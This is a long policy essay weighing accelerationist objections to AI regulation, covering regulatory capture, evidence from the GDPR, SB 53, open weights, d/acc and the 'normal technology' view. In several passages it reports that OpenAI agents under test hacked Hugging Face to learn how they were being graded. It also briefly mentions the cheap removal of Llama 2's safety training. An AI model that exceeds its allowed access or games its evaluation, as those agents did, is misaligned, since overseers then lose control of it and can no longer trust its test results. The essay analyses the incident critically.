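Accelerationists also object to AI regulation because of who would gain from it. They often conflate the claim that rules will protect the leading laboratories from competitors with the claim that central control of AI, by a government or a few companies, is the greatest danger AI poses. Either could be true without the other. A licensing system could make OpenAI and Anthropic richer without giving anyone tyrannical power, and control of AI could become concentrated even without regulation, because the largest models cost so much to train.

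### Baptists and bootleggers

Regulatory capture happens when rules come to serve the companies that lawmakers wanted to restrain. A standard American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airlines' routes and fares from 1938. *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) points out that the board never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline) in 40 years. The board did not regulate airlines that flew only within California, and in the early 1970s they charged about half as much as regulated airlines for trips of similar length. Congress began to dismantle the system in 1978.

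By then a separate agency set the safety rules for aircraft, and it kept them in place when the airlines started to compete. Flying became cheaper and safer. The example is therefore strong evidence against an AI agency that decides who may compete, but much weaker evidence against safety rules that any competent company can meet.

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle explained how rules that benefit a few businesses can win public support. In the American South, Baptists wanted the law to close liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the same law because it removed their legal competition on those days. The Baptists made the moral case for a law that was profitable for the bootleggers, and the two groups did not need to coordinate.

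Andreessen (2023) applied this model to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He published the essay in June, three weeks after Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI could destroy humanity. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". He expects the bootleggers to win because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive. He made the same comparison on his firm's podcast a month later (Fortune, 2023).

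Andreessen cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and says the same banks then grew larger. Several did, partly because they had bought failing rivals in 2008, before the Act existed. Better evidence of capture is that almost nobody opened a new bank in the years after the crisis. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated in 2014 that low interest rates and a weak economy would have caused at least three quarters of the fall in new banks without any new regulation. Regulation may have caused up to a quarter of it.

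### Little Tech

Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), has turned the argument into a political programme. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) says that companies which reach the top try to "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by getting governments to write rules that startups, or "Little Tech", cannot meet. *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, by the firm's policy staff, proposes that rules should cover harmful uses of AI but not the development of models. Using a chatbot to commit fraud would still be a crime, but developers would not need permission to train one.

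The firm has its own money at stake. Tech Policy Press' *The Little Tech Agenda Is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* argues that the firm's real objection is to a consumer regulator that might hurt the companies it has invested in. Some of those companies are large, including Elon Musk's xAI, which raised $6 billion in a single round in May 2024.

In November 2024 the firm also published a joint policy statement with Microsoft, *AI for startups* (Microsoft, 2024). Both partners wanted light rules. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. These positions are hard to reconcile with the simple version of the capture theory, in which large companies want regulation and small ones don't.

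### The charge against Anthropic

The capture argument became a government position in October 2025, when David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

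Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked the attack, called it "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Dario Amodei published a rebuttal and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Amodei's most specific point was that the California law Anthropic had supported exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

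The charge came back in September 2026, after Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accuses AI companies of wanting the government to suspend antitrust law so that they can form a cartel. The worry is reasonable, because antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back. An agreement that limited who may train large models would work much like the airline board, but one that capped how capable any model could be would make the leaders stop while everyone else caught up. A rival six months behind could draw level during a six-month pause, so a company trying to protect its lead would have little reason to want one.

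The fullest reply to the charge of bad faith is *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. It shows that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he did not work in technology, Amodei was discussing how superintelligence might destroy humanity. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped to get them to cooperate. In his own 2026 essay, Amodei asks for roughly what he wanted in 2017.

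Researchers with nothing to gain are also worried. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72 per cent wanted more priority for safety research. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, the method behind current AI, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the danger and Yoshua Bengio, an academic, turned to activism. The third, Yann LeCun, now runs a $3 billion AI company and is not worried. Three people are weak evidence, but this pattern is the opposite of what the capture theory would predict.

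This is convincing evidence that the fear is sincere, so Sacks was probably wrong about the motive, though he may still have been right about the effect. Yandle's Baptists were sincere too, and the bootleggers still profited. A sincere executive may also easily believe that the best rules are those the company already follows. Anthropic published a safety policy in 2023, so a law that requires every large developer to have one creates little extra work for Anthropic, while a rival without one has to develop it from scratch.

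Andreessen says that people who are paid to worry about AI are "probably" bootleggers. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated his essay, pointed out that Andreessen never applies this test to himself, although he will become much richer if AI succeeds. Arguments about motive settle little because nearly everybody in the debate has an interest in the outcome, so it is more useful to look at what rules have done to small companies.

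### What Europe's data law did

A rule favours large companies when compliance costs every company about the same. If lawyers and paperwork cost $1 million a year, a startup with annual revenue of $5 million spends 20% of it on compliance, while a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.01%.

The best-studied case is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It took effect in May 2018 and applies to almost anyone who handles the personal data of EU residents, with fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide revenue. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2 per cent. The missing new apps included good ones,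 since the number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40 per cent, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*.

These figures are probably too high. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, argue that Google removed many of the apps in its first big clear-out of outdated apps since the store opened. The store lost 116,654 apps on one day in late March 2018, about two months before the law took effect. Apple's store, which was subject to the same law, shrank only from 2.03 million apps to 1.96 million between the second and third quarters of that year. This badly weakens the claim about apps that disappeared. The claim about new apps is less affected, though Google had also become stricter about what it accepted.

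The law did deter some developers. When Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so it may understate the damage.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, examined whether large companies gained, which app counts don't show. They recorded which outside suppliers more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the law took effect, the websites were using 15 per cent fewer suppliers. The websites mostly dropped small suppliers and kept Google and Facebook, so market concentration rose by 17 per cent. A website owner who fears a fine has good reason to choose a supplier with a large legal department.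 *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, which followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months, also found that most suppliers lost market share while Google gained.

By the end of 2018 the overall rise in concentration had disappeared. It persisted only in advertising, where concentration had first risen by 25.3 per cent and was still 6.3 per cent higher than before. Accelerationists could answer that the effect faded because regulators hardly enforced the law that year, which Johnson and colleagues confirm. If so, a strictly enforced law might have protected Google and Facebook for longer.

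Large companies can also profit by selling compliance services. *The TCF doesn't really A(A)ID* (2026) examined Android apps that ask for users' consent through a common industry framework, and found that Google supplied the consent tool for 89.76 per cent of them. The same could happen in AI if small developers had to buy their safety tests from a leading laboratory.

In the year after the GDPR took effect, investors also made 26.1 per cent fewer venture deals a month with European startups, relative to deals with American ones, according to a study summarised in INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). For startups up to three years old, the fall was 30.3 per cent. A follow-up, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), found that much of the clear effect came from foreign investors.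 Deals led by American investors fell by 20.63 per cent, while those led by European investors fell by 12.98 per cent, which was not statistically significant. American investors may have stayed away because they did not know how European regulators would interpret a vague new law.

How much of this applies to AI depends on whom the law covers. The GDPR covered even individual developers with a single app, and a law on every business that uses AI would be similarly broad. Illinois's law on AI in hiring, for example, covers nearly every employer in the state. A law on frontier models would not apply to the thousands of startups that build products on somebody else's model.

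The EU's AI Act lies somewhere between. It puts its stricter requirements on "high-risk" systems in fields such as employment and education. Small companies also build these systems, and to help them the Act provides regulatory sandboxes, in which a company can test a system under supervision. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that a company which follows the sandbox plan in good faith faces no fines under the Act for what happens in the sandbox. The paper aims to refute the idea that regulation impedes innovation, but it describes this help without measuring whether it works.

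### Exempting the small

Exempting small companies from a regulation can protect them, but it can also discourage them from growing. French companies with 50 or more employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that companies just below 50 employees were unusually unlikely to innovate. When demand for their exports rose, these companies also responded with less innovation than others did. Many seem to have preferred to stay below the threshold.

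They estimate from this pattern that the rules act like a 2.6 per cent tax on profit and reduce innovation across the French economy by 5.7 per cent, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent. These estimates come from a model of the economy, so they are less certain than the dip below the threshold. The rules reduced small improvements but not radical inventions, because a company that expects to grow far beyond 50 employees has little reason to stop at 49.

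California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a startup that trains smaller models has no duties under it. All developers above that threshold must publish basic facts about those models and report serious safety incidents. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments, and they can be liable for up to $1 million for each violation.

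The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, which could have included a well-funded startup with no revenue. The governor signed the act in December on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the same $500 million revenue threshold.

The computing threshold alone exempts nearly everyone. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 400 trillion operations a second in practice, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million. Newer chips do the same work for less money, so the threshold will gradually reach smaller companies. SB 53 allows for this by requiring a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027.

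The French problem is also unlikely to be serious here. A company whose revenue triples every year goes from $450 million to $550 million in a little over two months, and it would have little reason to stop growing to avoid writing a report. Sacks's complaint about startups is therefore a weak objection to these two laws, though it may be a fair one to broader laws.

There is little measured evidence on AI laws yet, because SB 53 has applied only since January 2026 and the RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027. The figure people quote is Alexander's estimate, paraphrased in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, that safety rules add at most 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training. On a $140 million training run that would be up to $2.8 million, which a leading laboratory would hardly notice. But Alexander supports such rules, and the estimate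 needs checking against what companies spend.

The risk of regulatory capture is not necessarily a reason to have no rules. Noah (2026), writing from the left in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Donald Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but says that OpenAI and Anthropic should not design the rules.

### Central control as the greatest danger

Verdon, the founder of e/acc, cares more about who holds power than who makes money. He thinks AI will give its owners a large advantage in persuading, watching and if necessary coercing other people. If only a government and a few companies have advanced AI, nobody else can check their power. He argues that safety rules make this worse, because a government that can forbid a training run or track every chip decides who gets AI. He concludes that ordinary people should be free to own AI systems and the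 computing power to run them. His argument is much like the American one for the right to bear arms, though his hardware company could also profit from it.

Montana enacted a version of this right in 2025. Its Right to Compute Act requires any restriction on privately owning or using computers for lawful purposes to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. This test is demanding, but preventing a mass-casualty attack would surely count as a compelling interest, so the Act leaves room for some safety rules.

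The fear behind the argument is reasonable. *Who Aligns the Aligners?* (Byrne, 2026), a lawyer's response to Amodei's essay, objects that some advocates of regulation go straight to total state control without evidence that it is the right answer. Someone who worries about AI escaping human control should also worry about a few humans using it to control everyone else. Many dictatorships have ended because human officers refused orders, and a government with AI police and soldiers would no longer need human ones to cooperate.

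But the right to own a chip gives people less power than it seems to. One H100 would need about 8,000 years to carry out 10^26 operations. Frontier AI is concentrated mainly because it is expensive, and removing every safety rule would not change that. In its joint statement with Andreessen's firm, Microsoft describes its AI infrastructure as something "only a Big Tech company with our scope and size can afford". In practice, people who want their own AI depend on somebody else to train a model and publish its weights.

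### Open weights

Andreessen wants "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever". Publishing a model's weights lets a student study a model that would have cost millions to train, and lets a hospital run one without sending patients' records to another company. It also keeps prices down, because a free model that is nearly as good limits what companies can charge. Once many people have a copy, neither a company nor a government can take the model away. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is producing decisions that make AI less transparent and more consolidated.

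Releasing a model's weights makes it more transparent, but less so than releasing the code of ordinary software, which programmers can read line by line to find mistakes. Nobody can read billions of weights that way, though outside researchers can run experiments on them that a company might not allow on a closed model.

Publishing the weights also gives the model to people who want to misuse it. The developer may have trained it to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with a copy can retrain it to comply. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues undid most of the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Andreessen answers that the bad uses of AI are already crimes, which the police can prevent or prosecute, and that defenders will have AI too.

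Whether that is enough depends on how much harm one person can do. Suppose a model would let its user release a deadly virus, and nobody could stop the attack. If five companies have the model, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of letting this happen, the risk is about 0.5 per cent a year. If ten million people have it, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing the virus, the risk is about 63 per cent a year. The risk of tyranny, however, is higher if only the five companies have the model, because they could conspire to seize power and ten million people could not.

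Wide access to AI caused serious but not catastrophic harm through cyberattacks in 2026. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Open weights therefore contributed, but closing models did not stop all attackers from using them. The agency also said that the attacks were faster and cheaper than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen.

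For software, Andreessen's reply has some support. Companies can repair a flaw and send the repair to millions of computers within days. The best open models are also some months behind the closed ones, so defenders can use the stronger closed models to look for flaws first. Defending against biological threats takes much longer. Even the Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year.

### Defensive acceleration

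Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, shares e/acc's distrust of central power but not its indifference to which technologies are developed first. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he called his alternative "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He also fears concentrated control of AI, and ran a series of online polls about it. In every poll, most respondents preferred delaying highly advanced AI by ten years to letting a single group monopolise it. His followers don't represent the general public, but their answers suggest that a dislike of central control can be a reason to develop AI more slowly.

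Buterin observes that some technologies favour attack and others favour defence. Where defence is easy, people can live safely without a strong ruler, as the Swiss have done behind their mountains. He therefore wants to speed up defensive technologies, such as cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines against pandemics, mathematical proof that software has no security holes, and tools that help people judge what they read online without giving one authority the power to decide what is true. Drago also recommends this kind of differential development, but Buterin adds the condition that the defence should not itself put power in a few hands.

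d/acc addresses the weak point in the case for open weights. If clean air and quick tests could stop an engineered virus from spreading, letting ten million people have a capable model would be far less dangerous. The difficulty is that defences have to be in place before the attack. Ventilating schools and offices takes years, and it protects everyone who enters them, including people who did not pay, so markets tend to provide too little of it. Someone, most likely a government, has to pay. Andreessen also wants governments to work with companies on defence, but he would not slow anything down in the meantime.

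It is also not always clear which technologies are defensive. An AI system that finds security holes helps whoever runs it first, whether that person wants to repair them or break in. Research on how viruses evade vaccines can likewise be used for defence or attack.

Buterin doubts that speeding up defence will be enough if superintelligence arrives soon. In a January 2025 essay, he suggested making people legally liable for the harm their AI systems do and, if that proved too weak, building a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would need weekly approval from several international bodies to keep working. The approval would apply to all the chips or none, so the bodies could not shut down only one country's or company's chips. A few institutions could still halt most of the world's AI, which is the kind of central control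 that Verdon most wants to prevent.

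## Accelerationists who treat AI as an ordinary product

Many accelerationists think AI is closer to a spreadsheet than to a weapon. If they are right, Buterin's switch for the world's AI chips would make no sense. They regard AI as software that people own and control, so they think the courts and agencies that already deal with faulty products and dishonest people can deal with it too.

### From "math – code – computers" to "0%"

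The best-known statement of this view is Andreessen's June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes, he describes AI as "math – code – computers", which people build, own, use and control. He argues that animals want things because evolution made them compete to survive. AI has no such history, so he calls the idea that it might decide to kill us a "superstitious handwave". Fortune quotes his claim that AI will not come alive any more than a toaster will.

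He may be right that AI wants nothing, but it can still do harm in pursuit of a target. A chess program wants nothing either, yet it will take your queen whenever that helps it win. In 2026 OpenAI was testing hundreds of agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, when they got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, the agents were trying to find out how OpenAI was grading them.

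Andreessen has always considered AI important. He told Fortune in 2023 that it might be the most powerful technology anyone had invented, and his manifesto calls it "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone", which *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) quotes as typical of grand claims about AGI. In January 2026 he ranked AI above the internet and alongside electricity and the steam engine. These claims are consistent with his view that AI is a tool, but people usually handle very powerful tools with more care than household appliances.

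Sacks argued from the state of the market. On August 9, 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, he wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". By his account, the doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), on a blog that Tyler Cowen co-writes, reproduces his three reasons for thinking that the opposite was happening:

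- The leading models had similar scores on standard tests.
- Companies kept overtaking each other with new versions, which should be impossible once one of them has taken off.
- Models were specialising in coding, mathematics or a certain personality, and none was becoming all-knowing.

Sacks liked this situation, which he called "Goldilocks". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported that five American companies were competing at the frontier and no monopoly had formed. Sacks thought the most likely bad outcome was an alliance of corporate and state power, which competition makes harder to form. He also liked that open models offered most of the capability at a fraction of the cost, and that startups could build specialised applications on top of the general models. People still had to set the goals, write the prompts and check the results, so he considered predictions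 of mass job losses as overblown as predictions of AGI.

His three reasons are good evidence that no company had pulled far ahead of the others by August 2025, but much weaker evidence about how fast the technology was moving, because closely matched companies may all be advancing slowly or all quickly. The best-known forecast of a take-off, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, placed it in 2027, so the models of 2025 could not refute it. Competition among five companies is a safeguard against monopoly, but each may cut corners on safety to keep up with the others. Later events have also weakened the point about people setting the goals, since OpenAI gave its agents their task but the agents chose hacking as the means.

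Sacks said that the race was "highly dynamic" and that things could change. Since then he has relied more on arguments that don't depend on AI being an ordinary product. In January 2026 he warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race, Fortune reported. By August he was arguing on his podcast that proposed rules would protect incumbents and help China, according to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026).

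Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has become more emphatic. In June 2025 he said he disagreed with almost everything Dario Amodei says about AI, including the warning that it would wipe out large numbers of office jobs. He also said that the way to make AI safe was to develop it in the open. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) contrasts this with his remark a few weeks earlier that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. A week after giving the zero estimate, Huang said that laboratories that cannot control their systems should shut down (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down*, 2026).

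These remarks are consistent if Huang believes that every laboratory can control its systems. But somebody would have to check that, and the laboratories' word is not enough for him. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that he suspects their leaders of having "ulterior reasons" for their warnings. Taken literally, "shut down if you cannot control it" is also a stricter rule than California's SB 53, which mostly requires reports.

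Donald Trump agrees with Andreessen and Huang that AI will stay under control, but he describes it as more than an ordinary product, and his forecast of its importance is closer to that of the people he dismisses. *'Robots Will Not Be Taking Over'* (Nair, 2026) reports that he gave the assurance in its title when he phoned Huang during a live panel discussion in mid-September 2026, as part of a campaign against what he calls a "hoax". A week later he promised to speed up "super intelligence", according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). He then told the United Nations that whoever wins super intelligence "wins", as reported in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026).

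### Regulating uses instead of models

Accelerationists argue that if AI is a tool, the law should regulate how people use it, not how developers build models. Andreessen's firm proposes using product liability to make companies pay for injuries caused by defective products, consumer protection law to deal with deceptive selling, and criminal law to deal with crimes committed with AI. One advantage is that nobody has to define AI. Another is that a swindler faces the same penalty whether he used a chatbot or a telephone.

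But governments often regulate ordinary products as well as how people use them. American carmakers must certify that new cars meet federal safety standards, although drivers cause most crashes. Drug companies need approval before they sell a new drug. Calling AI a product therefore doesn't settle which rules it needs, and the proposal has to be tested on particular cases.

Suppose a defective chatbot tells people with chest pain whether they need a hospital. Out of every 10,000 users who are having a heart attack, it wrongly reassures 300, where a better-made one would have wrongly reassured 200. The defect has therefore harmed 100 people, but nobody can tell which 100. The chance that the defect was responsible is one in three for each of the 300. Civil courts usually require proof that the defect more likely than not caused the injury, so all 300 could sue and the company would pay nothing.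 Some courts award damages for a lost chance of recovery, but many do not.

A regulator who compared error rates would find the flaw quickly. Something similar happened with a sepsis predictor that the software company Epic sold to hundreds of American hospitals. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases among their patients, a failure rate that a doctor treating one patient could not have worked out.

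Existing law is also less settled than these accelerationists assume, because courts have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to bring product liability claims against Character.AI over a chatbot app that her son had used before his suicide. The European Union removed the doubt by passing a revised Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

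The example of a fraud tool best supports regulating how AI is used. Fraud is already a crime, and a company that makes a general-purpose model is no more to blame for a scam than the telephone company is. But the criminals are hard to catch. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024, nearly all of it from acts that were already illegal, and many of the criminals were abroad.

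Tools with few honest uses are harder to police under existing law. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, took action against Rytr, whose writing service could produce detailed customer reviews that had no basis in what the user had typed. In December 2025, under new leadership, the commission withdrew its order, saying that it burdened AI innovation. One can defend that decision, since Rytr had not posted any fake reviews itself, but anyone who relies on existing law needs agencies that are willing to enforce it.

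The proposal works least well for the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents acted outside their instructions. The main American law against hacking applies to people who break in intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI meant the agents to do it. Civil law fits the case better. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice from its website's chatbot, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A court could reason the same way about an agent. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that companies should be liable for what their agents do, but they want policymakers to make this clear, which suggests that existing law does not.

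A bigger problem is that OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, before any customer had used them, so a rule about uses would not have applied. A rule would have to cover how companies contain the systems they are developing. It need not be burdensome, since Kapoor and Narayanan think known methods would have prevented the incident.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the most careful case for the ordinary-technology forecast in *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that its large effects will take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not imply that AI is minor.

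Their main argument is that methods, applications and adoption move at different speeds. A laboratory can invent a better model in months. Turning it into a product people can rely on takes longer, and changing how people and organisations work takes longer still. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the essay, Narayanan splits adoption into two stages, making four in total.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
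|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same approaches |
| Products | An AI code editor | A model that passes tests may be unreliable at work |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Users have to learn, and risky uses need safety checks |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Organisations, laws and habits have to change |

The history of electric factories shows why the last stage takes so long. Many factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

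Narayanan finds the same gap in AI. About 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. If it made those hours a quarter more productive, labour productivity would rise by 0.1 to 0.9 per cent. In a guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the two add that almost a year after OpenAI equipped ChatGPT with models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users tried them on any given day. Both figures are over a year old, but they show that people can have access to a technology without using it much.

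The second half of the essay is about control. People who fear superintelligence often assume that whatever is most intelligent will end up in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that power also depends on what a system has access to, and that human abilities come largely from tools, which now include AI. Computers easily beat people at chess because raw calculation decides the game, but Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks are like that. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outdo trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Shin (2025) summarises a discussion of the essay among machine-learning practitioners, who were unconvinced about persuasion because chatbots already seem to strongly influence some vulnerable teenagers.

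It follows that people can control an AI system without using another, superhuman AI, even if the system does not share its owner's values. A bank can limit what cashiers pay out and require a second signature on large sums without having managers who are cleverer than the cashiers. The essay proposes similar measures for AI, including audits and circuit breakers that stop a system when something goes wrong. It describes making models harmless in themselves as less promising, comparing this to "trying to make a computer that cannot be used for bad things". A model that writes a polite email to a stranger has no way to distinguish marketing from the start of a scam, but a spam filter can check who is sending the email and how often.

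In their 2025 guide the two wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They retreated from this in September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, writing that controlling agents is not a solved problem and will need steady investment as the agents improve. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had given too little attention to dangers that arise during development, and had underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking. They still think control can keep up, but they now call themselves "cautiously optimistic".

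### Why Narayanan and Kapoor are not accelerationists

Accelerationists could borrow much of this, and the two oppose some of the same laws as accelerationists do. In a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue against trying to stop the spread of powerful models by restricting what companies may release. They say rivals can match a leading model within months, so the restrictions would have to keep getting stricter to work. A single discovery that made training cheap could then defeat them and leave society with no other defences prepared.

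Their alternative is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, which would require a lot from governments. They want public money to help hospitals, schools and power grids find security holes, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They also support transparency rules, audits and legal protection for outside safety researchers, and they call export controls on chips a modest measure. This is close to Buterin's defensive acceleration, but they don't share his wish to speed up technology as such.

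They also don't share the aim that defines accelerationism. They advise governments to promote the spread of useful applications, and are fairly indifferent to how fast the underlying models improve. Regulation can help with that spread. For example, an American law of 2000 made businesses willing to use electronic signatures by giving them the same legal force as ink ones. In one of his slides, Narayanan tells the audience to worry about "unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence", a warning few venture capitalists would give. In September 2026 he and Kapoor proposed standards for how AI companies run themselves, as a way to "pace the frontier".

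A legal scholar reviewing the essay in Jotwell points out that it does not argue against laws on the harms AI already does, such as deepfakes. A reviewer for the technology publisher O'Reilly thinks it includes too little about scale. Unlike a prejudiced manager, who turns down applicants one at a time, a biased hiring program can turn them down at thousands of companies at once. On this view, AI is a tool, but the scale of the harm it can do is still a reason to regulate it.

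In November 2026 the two joined Rishi Bommasani, another AI policy researcher, to announce a new research organisation, STABL. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI "a transformative general-purpose technology" and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of change in society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the models improve. They mean "transformative" in the way electricity was, so they are still forecasting that AI will be an ordinary technology.

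They explain their position with a chart that sorts people by how seriously they take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously and expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Some of the industry's harshest critics share that expectation, so they concentrate on slowing the models. Others take only the obstacles seriously and try to keep existing professions and institutions as they are. The three authors want to take both seriously. If clinical trials are delaying new drugs, for example, they would ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe. An accelerationist who thinks AI is one more product, and that it will spread by itself once regulators stand aside, belongs in the remaining corner of the chart, for people who take neither the potential nor the obstacles seriously.

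The statement also gives more space to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves AI. The 2025 essay hardly discussed it because its authors thought the obstacles lay outside the models. Now it is the first item on their research agenda. They report a "growing chasm" between AI's rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check and its progress on open-ended tasks. When they had agents write AI research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

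### The charge of denial

In May 2026 Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, said that the most hardline accelerationists and the anti-AI left both deny that AI is transformative. The comparison is understandable, because critics need not plan for AI's success if it is mostly hype, and investors need not accept special rules if it is an ordinary product.

The charge is only partly fair to the people in this section. Sacks praised the models' progress in the same post that mocked the doomers, and Andreessen compares AI to electricity. Their weakness is that they describe AI as enormously powerful when they list its benefits and as a mere tool when they list its risks. If AI lets whoever has it "win", as Trump told the United Nations, it must also be able to do a lot of damage.

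Narayanan and Kapoor have a better answer to Ball, which is that forecasts about society differ from forecasts about models. In their guide, they write that effects will be "slow and gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". Someone can therefore accept every new proof and benchmark result and still expect hospitals, courts and factories to change over decades. A model cannot remove external limits on the pace of change by redesigning itself. For example, a cleverer designer would not have shortened the trial of Moderna's vaccine. Narayanan and Kapoor have also changed their minds in public when events went against them, which people in denial rarely do.

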